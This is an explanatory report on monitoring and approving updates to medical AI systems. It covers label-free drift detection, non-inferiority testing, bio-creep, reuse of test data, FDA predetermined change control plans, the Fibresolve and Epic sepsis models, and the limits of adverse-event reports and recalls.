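Some methods use no labels from live use. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), by researchers at JPMorgan Chase, replaces true errors with estimated ones and adjusts the alarm threshold to control false alarms. It performed well on several real datasets. But the estimator learns from past data, which may not include new kinds of failure. Zhang and colleagues object that the guarantees of label-free monitoring depend on assumptions that are hard to check. In one of their image experiments, a label-free monitor never raised an alarm.

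### When the grader changes

If the hospital uses a hosted model as its grader, the provider may update the grader too. A fall in the assistant's scores could then mean that the drafts are worse or that the grader has become stricter.

Li separates the two with a fixed set of items that humans have already graded. The current grader rescores these items at regular intervals, and a second sequential test tracks the gap between its scores and the human ones. The items never change, so only a change in the grader can move the gap. If this test raises an alarm before the main one, or soon enough after it, the method attributes the alarm to the grader.

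In one experiment, Li replaced the grader, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The grader scored one of 200 human-graded items again after every five new items. The method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another, and never attributed it to the system under test. This was an easy case, because a lenient grader raises scores and the main test checked only for falls. When Li instead told the grader to be stricter, the method wrongly attributed the change to the system in 10 of 120 runs on the first dataset and in none on the second.

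The number of human-graded items matters a great deal. With 50 such items, and one repeat for every 20 new items, the method wrongly blamed the system in 48 of 60 runs in which an artificial change had made the grader harsher. This happened because the main test raised an alarm before the slower test had enough data. Clinicians graded drafts for 400 messages in January, so the hospital could use 200 of those drafts. It would have to replace them if its standards changed, for example if it began asking for shorter replies.

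Another limitation is that the method flags only the grader when the grader and the assistant both get worse in the same month. The hospital would then have to restore the old grader, or have people grade a sample, before concluding that the assistant had not gotten worse.

### Advice that changes the outcome

Labels can also be misleading when someone has acted on the system's advice. Suppose the assistant flags 100 messages as urgent, and 40 of the patients would have a heart attack without help. Nurses call all 100, and treatment prevents 30 of the heart attacks. The hospital's records show ten heart attacks among the 100 flagged patients, so the assistant appears to have been right 10% of the time instead of 40%. More effective treatment would make it look even less accurate. A developer who trained the next version on these records might also teach it that the symptoms are fairly safe.

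The error can also go the other way. If nurses see that the assistant has marked a message as routine before they judge it themselves, and the records treat their judgment as the correct answer, the assistant will appear to agree with them more often than it would if they judged independently.

Collecting more labels doesn't solve either problem. The cleanest solution would be to hide the assistant's flag for some randomly chosen patients and compare their outcomes with those of the other patients, but this would be hard to justify for possible heart attacks. A safer option is to have clinicians who can't see the flag judge each message on the day it arrives. This measures whether the flag was reasonable, but it can't show whether the assistant improved patients' health.

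Feng, Emerson and Simon raise the same problem for the cancer blood test. The test's results will probably affect what patients and doctors do, so the correct answer may be impossible to measure.

### Deciding that an update is no worse

When a provider releases a new version, the hospital usually needs to know only that it isn't much worse than the old one, not that it is better. Finding no difference in an ordinary test doesn't show that the versions are equal, though it is a common mistake to conclude that they are. A small enough test will nearly always find no difference, so under this rule a version is more likely to be approved if it is tested less.

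A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. The hospital first chooses a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss of performance that still counts as "no worse". The test assumes that the loss is at least that large until the data show otherwise. The hospital calculates a range for the difference in performance between the versions and approves the new one only if the largest loss in that range is smaller than the margin.

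For example, suppose clinicians find 90% of the old version's drafts acceptable, and the hospital sets a margin of three points. It tests the new version on 400 different messages and again gets 90%. Although the scores are identical, the lower 95% bound on the difference is −3.5 points, so the hospital can't approve the update.

The hospital would do better to give both versions the same 400 messages. If exactly one of the two drafts is acceptable for 6% of the messages, and each version wrote half of those acceptable drafts, the lower bound is −2.0 points and the update passes. Using the same messages removes most of the variation caused by some messages being harder than others.

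No formula can set the margin. A loss of three points may be acceptable for the tone of a reply but not for emergencies. The hospital should set the margin before testing, because anyone who has already seen a loss of 2.5 points will be tempted to call three points acceptable.

### Bio-creep

A model can pass every one of these tests as it is updated and still end up far worse than the version the hospital first approved. If each test allows a loss of three points and each update loses two, ten updates lose 20 points. Researchers noticed this problem in drug trials, where each new drug could be slightly worse than the latest one, and called it bio-creep.

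In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined how likely this is for medical software. They simulated a manufacturer that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic model, and judged each version by its sensitivity (the share of sick patients it identifies) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). An update had to be better on one measure and could be up to five points worse on the other.

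In the first scenario, each proposed update lowered either sensitivity or specificity by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the measure that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update was therefore within the margin, but any two consecutive updates together lowered both measures. When the policy compared each update only with the latest approved version, it approved about nine updates, and both measures fell from about 79% to 72%.

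Feng and colleagues also tested policies that compare each update with the original version, or with every version approved so far. The policy that used every approved version also had an error budget, which limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 time points. The table gives sensitivity, and results for specificity are similar.

| Policy | Final sensitivity when updates slowly get worse | Final sensitivity when updates improve, then alternately decline and recover | Average sensitivity when every update is a large improvement |
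|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |
| Compare with the latest version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 77.1% |
| Compare with the original | 77.9% | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Compare with all earlier versions, with an error budget | 77.8% | 79.9% | 75.3% |

Comparing each update with the original prevents a long decline below the starting point, but it does little to protect later gains. In the second scenario, the original was weak, so nearly any update could pass, even one much worse than the current version. Comparing with the current version worked best there and worst in the first scenario. The hospital can't know in advance which scenario it is in, so it has good reason to compare with both versions.

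The policy with an error budget did well in the first two scenarios, but it was slower to approve good updates. In the third scenario, patients would have had an inferior version for longer, and the policy's average sensitivity was 75.3%, compared with 79.0% for a policy that approved everything. The budget also needs a time window, because a policy that had to keep its errors under a fixed limit forever would eventually have almost no budget left and would approve hardly anything.

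The hospital also needs to be able to run the original model to compare against it on new messages. If the provider has retired the January model, the hospital can compare only against the saved drafts and grades for the January messages, which may no longer resemble what patients write.

### Using the same test data again

The hospital's 400 messages took clinicians time to grade, so the hospital will want to reuse them for every update. But a developer who learns whether each version passed can keep changes that happen to suit those 400 messages, perhaps without meaning to.

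In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), measured how much damage this can do. They simulated a developer who submits 50 updates, each tested at the 10% significance level on the same 100 cases. The developer sees only whether each update passed, not the cases or the scores. The original model was already the best possible, so every update was worse.

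In 75% of the simulations, the developer got at least one of these inferior updates approved. By the end, the model appeared in the tests to have improved by at least 0.02 on a standard accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, but on new data it had worsened by an average of 0.025. This developer was trying to exploit the test, so 75% is not an estimate for ordinary developers.

Using fresh data for every update would solve the problem, but grading it would take a lot of time. If a clinician needs three minutes to grade a draft, grading both versions' drafts for 400 new messages takes 40 hours. With 20 updates a year, this comes to 800 hours, nearly half of one person's working year.

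The alternative is to reuse the data and demand stronger evidence. The developer's next update may depend on which earlier ones passed, so 15 updates create 32,767 (2^15 − 1) possible tests. The simplest correction divides the error budget among all of them, which makes approval very difficult. Feng and colleagues developed less wasteful corrections. In one, when an update passes, its share of the budget goes to later tests. In another, the developer specifies in advance exactly how it would produce future updates, and updates that stay close to the plan are easier to approve.

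In a simulation with 800 test cases and 15 mostly beneficial updates, an average of two updates passed under the simplest correction and 5.5 passed under the method with a plan. The final model scored 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 without it. A hospital could apply the same principle with little extra effort by hiding half of its graded messages from whoever writes the system prompt and using them only to test major changes.

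| Remedy | What it prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing with the original version | A long decline below the first approved version | It may allow later gains to disappear, and the old version has to remain available |
| Fresh test data | Updates that suit only the old test cases | Many hours of expert grading for each update |
| A limited error budget | An accumulation of wrong approvals | Slower approval of good updates |

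### When patients and practice change

All these guarantees assume that the test data resemble data from the patients the system will serve next. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that earlier protections against bio-creep hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

Feng and colleagues simulated repeated updates under changing conditions. The proposed updates were worse than the approved version on average, but the changing conditions made some of them look better for a while. The policy with an error budget approved some of these and finished with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original model would have finished with 77%.

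They therefore doubt that a fully automatic policy can run indefinitely. They suggest instead that human experts do a thorough review every couple of years, with automatic approval of updates in between.

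## Approving future changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already allows something similar for medical devices. A company can submit a plan for later changes, called a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), together with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the company can make those changes without a new submission.

Without a plan, a company has to make a new submission before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. For most AI devices this means a 510(k), in which the company shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found that the FDA took a median of 151 days to clear AI devices this way in 2024. New kinds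 of devices, with no earlier equivalent, took 372 days through a route called De Novo. These figures include new products, and some updates qualify for a shorter 510(k). But at the 151-day median, a company that waited for each clearance before submitting the next change could release only two significant updates a year.

In the meantime, patients get the older version, even if the company has already fixed one of its weaknesses. Companies also have a reason to save up changes for one large submission. If the combined update causes harm, it is harder to find out which change was responsible.

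### From a proposal to final guidance

In an April 2019 discussion paper, the FDA proposed approving changes in advance. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress did not give the FDA explicit authority for them until December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025 with the same three parts.

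The table shows what each part contains. The examples imagine that a company sells the hospital's message assistant as a medical device.

| Part | What the company sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, the performance it should reach, and whether every site gets it | Replace the language model with a newer version, for the same adult patients |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining methods, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Give both versions the same 400 messages; allow a loss of at most three points; allow no missed emergencies among the 60 planted ones |
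| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and how the tests reduce the risks | A newer model's errors may be harder to spot, so repeat the test in which nurses look for faulty drafts |

The third part covers combinations because changes that are harmless alone can do damage together, as in OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025.

A plan can't cover changes to what the device is for. A company that wants to offer a clinicians' tool directly to patients, for example, should expect to make a new submission. The FDA also wants the plan to contain a limited number of specific changes that the company can test, so a promise to "improve the model" would not qualify. If an update fails those tests, the company can't release it under the plan. Significant changes to the plan itself also need review.

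A plan like the one in the table would cover the message assistant's new model in March. It wouldn't cover July's booking tool, which adds a function the plan doesn't describe, or November's move into the children's clinic, which adds a new group of patients. The EU's AI Act has a comparable exemption for changes a provider planned in advance.

### Fibresolve

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. More than 200 other lung diseases can resemble it. When a scan is inconclusive, doctors may have to remove a piece of lung to diagnose the disease, and some patients die from the operation. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024 and approved its change plan at the same time.

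*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes an update under that plan. Version 1 used only the CT scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath), then combines the two models' results. If any of the extra information is missing, the software uses version 1.

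The researchers ran both versions on the 300 patients from the original study, 83 of whom had the disease. Version 2 had to meet the original pass marks of sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%. It also had to be non-inferior to version 1, with a margin of minus 10 percentage points on each measure.

| Measure | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
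| Sensitivity | 41.0% (34 of 83) | 44.6% (37 of 83) | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% (188 of 217) | 88.0% (191 of 217) | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Version 2 passed easily, since the lower ends of both intervals are far above minus 10. But both intervals include zero, so the study doesn't establish that version 2 is better. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients. The published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them and version 1 about two, a split that chance could produce. On the thin-slice scans that Fibresolve is meant for, version 2 identified one more patient with the disease, out of 40.

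The margin was generous, since it would have allowed sensitivity to fall to 31%, missing about eight more of the 83 patients. IMVARIA had based it on the lower end of the 95% interval for version 1 and fixed it in the plan in advance, so nobody could adjust it after seeing the results. But this method gives a looser margin when the original study is small, because fewer patients give a wider interval. With ten times as many patients, it would have given a margin of about three points for sensitivity.

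The fallback also makes the versions look more alike. Twenty-nine of the 300 patients had no record of forced vital capacity, so both versions used the same model for them and had to give the same results. This has little effect here, but it could hide a real loss in a device that used its fallback for half of its patients.

### What the comparison leaves open

Testing both versions on the same patients is much cheaper than a new clinical study, and none of these patients were in the training data. But IMVARIA already knew how version 1 had scored on them. If it tests versions 3 and 4 on them too, it will be in the position of Feng and colleagues' simulated developer, who won approval for worse updates by repeatedly using the same test data. Reusing the data once is a small risk, but the risk grows with each update, and the company can produce updates faster than it can recruit patients.

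The cohort is also old and narrow. The cases came from two US centres' records from 2005 to 2018, and 86% of the patients were white. The comparison can therefore show that version 2 does about as well as version 1 on those patients, but not how well either works on the patients doctors see now.

Live use would provide newer cases, but their correct diagnoses arrive slowly. In the original study, the median time from first assessment to final diagnosis was 213 days. Using the device could also make it harder to monitor. Surgical tissue was available for 95% of the study's patients, but Fibresolve is meant to help some patients avoid surgery, so the more doctors rely on it, the fewer tissue samples there will be to check it against.

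At least one author is affiliated with IMVARIA, so the evidence for the update comes at least partly from the company that sells it. This is normal for medical devices, and the plan limited the company's freedom to choose a favourable test. But IMVARIA keeps the details of the model and its training private, and the registries and institutions that hold the patient data control who can use them. An independent group would need the company's cooperation to repeat the comparison. It would be especially useful to know whether IMVARIA tried other candidates on these patients before settling on version 2.

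Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues say in one place that an update is compared with the "originally authorized version" and in another that it is compared with the "prior authorized version". These are the same for the first update but differ from version 3 onward, when comparing only with the prior version would permit bio-creep. The original pass marks would limit the decline, but sensitivity could still fall from 44.6% to just above 30% before an update failed them.

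### How many devices have a plan

Of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorised in 2024, 28 (16.7%) had a change plan, according to Almarie and colleagues, who read the FDA's public summaries. Radiology had by far the most devices and accounted for 15 of the 28 plans, but only 12% of its devices had one, compared with 30% of devices in all other fields. Plans were more common for devices from American companies (17 of 71) than for those from foreign companies (11 of 97).

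Almarie and colleagues suggest that companies were unsure how to meet the FDA's expectations. The final guidance came out only in December 2024, so nearly all of these companies had to prepare their submissions without it. Some may also have had no specific changes to describe. A company that expects to rebuild its model but can't yet predict how has little to put in a plan.

A count of plans also doesn't show how many companies have used one, or whether the updates were good. People outside the company and the FDA would often have trouble telling whether a later version is worse than the first, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries gave both the sensitivity and specificity of the first version.

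Plans cover changes that a company makes on purpose. In January 2025, the FDA published separate draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, including after sale. According to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, one group objected that the draft "encourages, but does not require" monitoring and does not clearly outline mechanisms such as periodic reports or outside audits. The American Medical Association was largely positive and urged the FDA to finalise the guidance. Under the draft, a company could have a detailed plan for testing its updates but no firm duty to check for drift between them.

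### More uncertainty before sale, more monitoring after it

Most of the FDA's experience is with AI that does one defined task, such as marking a suspicious area on a scan. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counted about 1,450 authorised AI devices and found no sign that any used generative AI, which produces open-ended text or images. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes a narrow exception, a tool from the company UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The tool uses a language model to talk to patients, but a fixed protocol, supervised by clinicians, governs the care.

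On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, with 26 questions for the public. According to the FDA's web page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the paper is neither guidance nor a proposal to change policy. The page leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

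According to the paper, nobody can test every question a patient might ask, so the FDA is considering an approach modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first undergo standardised tests of its clinical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. The company would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the device on real cases without showing its answers to the people providing care. In both stages, the company would test the finished device, including its instructions and safeguards, not just the underlying model.

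The most consequential idea is a trade. The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible forms of monitoring:

- The company repeats the standardised tests at intervals and compares the results with thresholds it set in advance.
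- Clinicians regularly review a sample of real inputs and outputs.
- The company watches for drift caused by changes in the patients, the data or the model's components.

Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests one fixed version of a device on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. Monitoring can catch failures that nobody predicted.

 

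That argument is stronger for rare or mild failures than for common and serious ones. Suppose a device handles 1,000 cases a week and clinicians check a random 50 of them. If it fails in one case in 1,000, a study of 300 patients before sale has a 74% chance of finding no failures. The weekly reviews would find the first failure after 20 weeks on average, when about 20 patients had received a wrong answer. If the device fails in 4% of cases, the same study would almost certainly have revealed the problem before sale. The reviews would probably reveal it in the first week, but by then about 40 patients would have received a wrong answer. The argument also assumes that reviewers can recognise a failure when they see it, but for a disease like pulmonary fibrosis that may take months.

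Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that the FDA would approve future changes in advance. Earlier FDA guidance allowed device makers to settle some remaining questions about effectiveness with data collected after sale, but in the experience of Lenz's firm, the agency has been reluctant to accept this. Lenz also points out that under the quality rules for device makers, a design change after release triggers new testing, but a drift in performance without a design change may not.

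The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) objects to the comparison with doctors. The Chamber, a business federation, wants tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when a patient needs urgent care, because a test of "competency" implies a general ability that a device may not have. UK AISI found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on some tasks, which supports this concern because a good overall score can hide a weakness on a particular task.

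### When a supplier changes the model

Many companies that build generative devices will rent the underlying model from another company. The supplier can then change the device without the device maker's involvement, much as the hospital's provider did in September. A change plan doesn't fit this case well, because the device maker has to describe the change in advance and may not know what the supplier intends. The maker could write a general entry, such as "move to the supplier's next version and repeat all the tests", but this works only if the supplier gives notice and keeps the old version running until the tests are finished.

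The FDA asks how device makers should detect such changes, and which changes need its permission. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the options range from a note in the company's own quality records to FDA authorisation before the change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to enforce if the supplier updates its model for thousands of customers at once and only one of them makes a medical device.

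Innolitics advises device makers to negotiate for advance notice of changes and for the right to stay on a fixed version. In 2024, it also asked the FDA whether a nightly performance test would be enough to catch an unannounced change. Unlike log-probability tracking, such a test could show whether the device had become worse at its task, but it would have to be a sequential test.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary file for each foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other companies build products. The developer would give the FDA confidential information about the model's training data, known failures in health care and safeguards, and about its own commitments to announce updates. Device makers could then refer to the file in their submissions, with the developer's permission. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026), and each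 device maker would still have to show that its product was safe and effective.

The commitment to announce updates would be the most useful item in the file for continuous assurance, provided the device maker also received the announcements. The FDA would keep the file confidential, so a device maker might otherwise depend on information it had never seen. The FDA acknowledges that model developers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file worthwhile. Device makers could give developers some incentive by choosing models that have such a file, but a large developer may earn too little from medical devices for this to matter.

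### Who should do the monitoring

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and the commenters disagreed. Similar disagreements had emerged in 2025, when the agency asked how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use. MedTech Dive reported that patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, medical groups said manufacturers should be responsible for that reporting, and device companies opposed monitoring requirements that would apply to every device. The American Hospital Association suggested making clearance easier for companies that submitted detailed monitoring plans, according to the trade magazine 24x7.

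The hospitals' position matters because they hold much of the evidence. A device maker can repeat its standardised tests alone, but it can't find out whether a patient later had a heart attack unless a hospital tells it. Even if the FDA made manufacturers solely responsible, they would still need hospitals to provide records and clinicians' time.

Covington expects that formal policy on generative devices could take months or years. Companies that want to sell one before then have to work out with the FDA, case by case, how much evidence is enough. In MedTech Dive, Suzanne Levy Friedman, a partner at the law firm Honigman, said that "no one really wants to be the guinea pig". If the FDA does accept less evidence before sale, patients' safety will depend more on whether companies finish the studies they promise for afterwards.

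## What surveillance of medical devices has found after approval

The FDA's system for tracking medical devices after sale developed around hardware such as stents and hip implants. Studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that it can't yet reliably detect AI devices whose accuracy has fallen. If it could, the FDA could more safely accept less evidence before sale.

### Where the evidence comes from

| Source | How it works | Main weakness for AI devices |
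|---|---|---|
| Adverse-event reports | Companies and health facilities tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions | Someone has to notice a problem and connect it with the device |
| Recalls | A company corrects a device or takes it off the market | A company may fix software without calling the fix a recall |
| Ordered follow-up studies | The FDA requires a company to study its device after approval | Few AI devices take the route to market where this is most common |
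| Registries | Hospitals record every patient who receives a type of device, and what happens to them later | Staff have to record outcomes for years |
| Local checks | A hospital compares a device's results with its own patients' outcomes | Many hospitals lack the staff or data |

Registries and local checks can give a failure rate because they include patients who had no problems. If a registry of 10,000 hip implants records 300 repeat operations, the rate is 3%, and surgeons can compare it with the rate for other implants. Three hundred event reports about an AI device are hard to interpret without knowing whether hospitals used it ten thousand times or ten million.

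### Adverse-event reports

A manufacturer has to tell the FDA when its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or when it malfunctioned in a way that would probably cause one if it happened again. The usual deadline is 30 days, or five if the public needs urgent protection. The FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, searched MAUDE for 823 AI devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023, little more than one per device on average. Two products, a laboratory system that identifies microbes and a home blood-glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them (63%). Babic and colleagues also state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports. This contradicts their table, in which the four most-reported product types together account for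 only 82%.

These two products aren't necessarily the least safe. They may have more users, or their makers may report problems more diligently.

The reports also lack details an investigator would need. All 943 omitted the location of the event, and 32% omitted its date, compared with 22% for medical devices in general. The report categories can also mislead. Two reports were labelled "death", but neither linked the death to the device. Another, labelled "injury", concerned a heart test that had wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer traced the error to a human analyst, not the software. A patient-monitoring platform that had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people had only two reports, both labelled "malfunction". Ranking these products by the number or category of their reports would therefore misrepresent their risks.

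### Why gradual decline goes unreported

Event reports work best when a device breaks, because someone can usually see the failure. An AI device can be wrong about a patient while working as designed. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease in a patient who turns out to be healthy. This isn't a malfunction, since one in five patients with that estimate should be healthy. If only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate had the disease, the device would be badly miscalibrated, but no report about a single patient could reveal this.

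A fall in sensitivity is just as hard to see. Suppose 50 hospitals use a device that detects 90% of cases of a certain cancer, and each hospital sees ten cases a year. If new scanners reduce the detection rate to 85%, the device will miss 75 cases a year instead of 50. But the average hospital will go from one missed case a year to one and a half, which would give nobody there good reason to report a malfunction.

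Doctors may also ignore a tool that doesn't help them. They have no duty to report that a device is useless, so the FDA may never learn that they have stopped relying on it.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers report every three months on significant changes to a device's training data or to the conditions in which hospitals use it. They also suggest checking whether similar patients get similar results. The reports would address the right problem, but a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about. In the example of the new scanners, the manufacturer would depend on hospitals to tell it about the change.

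### Recalls

A recall can remove a product from use or correct it, for example with a software update or a new warning. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records up to November 2024 and found 182 recalls of 60 devices (6.3%). Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, so the recall system does catch some devices that give wrong results.

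About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the share for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. Some devices had several recalls, which could distort this figure, but first recalls also came early. An estimated 3.4% of devices had a first recall within a year of clearance, and 8.2% within five years. The early timing suggests that many faults were already present at launch and that testing before sale could have found some of them.

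Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). Publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of private ones. Neither result proves a cause. For example, large companies may sell to more hospitals, so more people could find a fault.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, 43 of which companies had recalled by August 2024. The researchers checked whether each device appeared in MAUDE or in the safety notices that manufacturers publish in 18 European countries.

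| Where the device appeared | Devices | Devices recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Companies recalled 27% of the devices that appeared in MAUDE and 3% of the others, so a report there is a useful warning. But 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no report in MAUDE. The number recalled without an earlier report may be higher, because the analysis records whether a device ever had a report, not whether the report came before the recall. Some European notices may also give no early warning, because they announce corrective actions and could be describing the same repair as the American recall.

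The kind of device made the largest difference to recall rates. Companies had recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware but only 2.1% of software-only devices. The gap may exist because hardware can fail in more ways, or because companies quietly correct software through routine updates. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count updates that companies had not labelled as recalls, so a low recall rate is weak evidence that AI software is safe.

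"Usage" problems, which include people using a device differently from how its maker expected, were the most common type recorded for recalled devices, affecting 12 of the 43. Ren and colleagues estimate that such problems roughly tripled the risk of recall, but the interval runs from almost no effect to an elevenfold increase. The message assistant's move into the children's clinic is a change of this kind, and a test of the software alone would not detect it.

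This study's evidence on earlier testing is less clear than Lee's. Companies had recalled 2.6% of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% of those without one. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences, recall was most clearly linked to public records that didn't show whether a study existed. Devices with such records had an estimated 39% higher risk of recall, but the interval ran from 16% lower to about three and a half times as high.

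### Follow-up studies

The FDA can require a follow-up study as a condition of premarket approval, its most demanding route to market. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that only three of 691 AI devices took that route, while 668 went through the 510(k) process. It also found six randomised trials among the 368 devices with published study details. The FDA can order surveillance of some lower-risk devices too, but for most AI devices, whether anyone runs a trial depends largely on the company.

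Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials that tested these devices on patient outcomes. They collected the trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of every AI device it had authorised by December 5, 2025, and searched for publications.

| Evidence | Devices | Share of 1,357 |
|---|---|---|
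| Linked to a registered trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Patient outcomes as the main measure | 3 | 0.2% |

Patient outcomes here include death, serious illness and quality of life. Most of the other trials measured less direct outcomes, such as whether the device gave the correct diagnosis. Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices, but only three of the 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial. Industry sponsored 32 of the 34 trials.

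Companies may still have tested the other 1,323 devices. Ren and colleagues found clinical performance studies for 505 of their 903 devices, or 56%. Many such studies test a device on old patient records, and companies often don't register these studies. Abulibdeh and colleagues could also have missed private studies and trials that the FDA's summaries didn't mention. They didn't compare AI devices with ordinary ones, so they can't say whether AI devices are unusual.

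Some devices need a trial of patient outcomes more than others. If software measures the volume of a heart chamber, a comparison with expert measurements may be enough. For a device that tells doctors whom to treat first, accuracy doesn't guarantee better outcomes, because doctors may ignore a correct warning or act on it too late. Trials are slow, though, and Abulibdeh and colleagues note that a company may have replaced the version under test by the time a trial ends.

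Only 12 of the 34 registered trials had posted results. Some of the others may still have been running, and the figure doesn't measure how well companies comply when the FDA orders a study. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the trade in the FDA's discussion paper. Once a device is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry a study that might count against the device. Lee and colleagues suggest clearances that lapse unless the company supplies confirming data, which would give it a reason to finish the study.

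### The Epic sepsis model

Epic makes the software that many American hospitals use for patient records. In 2018, it released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared the model's alerts with the records of 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. According to the NHLBI, a US government research institute, 2,552 of the stays involved sepsis, and the model missed 1,709 of them (67%). The model also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, which implies that only about one alert in eight was for a patient with sepsis. The study was published in 2021, when the records were about two years old.

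The researchers and Epic were measuring different things, which complicates the result's frequent use as an example of a good model failing at a new site. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports one researcher's view that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but that its definition of sepsis, based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to doctors. A hospital relying on Epic's figures would therefore have had evidence about a different question from the one its doctors cared about.

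Performance also varied by site, and the same sepsis model could be useful in one place and worse than guessing in another. Researchers often measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. According to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, outside tests of the first version of Epic's model gave AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83.

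Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it during 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The first version kept running in the background without sending alerts, so the researchers could compare both versions on the same patients.

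| Measure | First version, range across sites | Second version, range across sites |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The second version did better at every site. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases. This required a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia. Although both used the same product, Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

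The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in the first hour and had no blood count, because the model can't give a reliable score that early without one. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Including them lowers the share of cases the model caught there to about 42% (0.60 × 0.70), though some may have been so ill on arrival that doctors didn't need a prediction.

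False alarms remained common. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the site, to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. Nurses who get that many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, so a hospital also has to check how staff respond.

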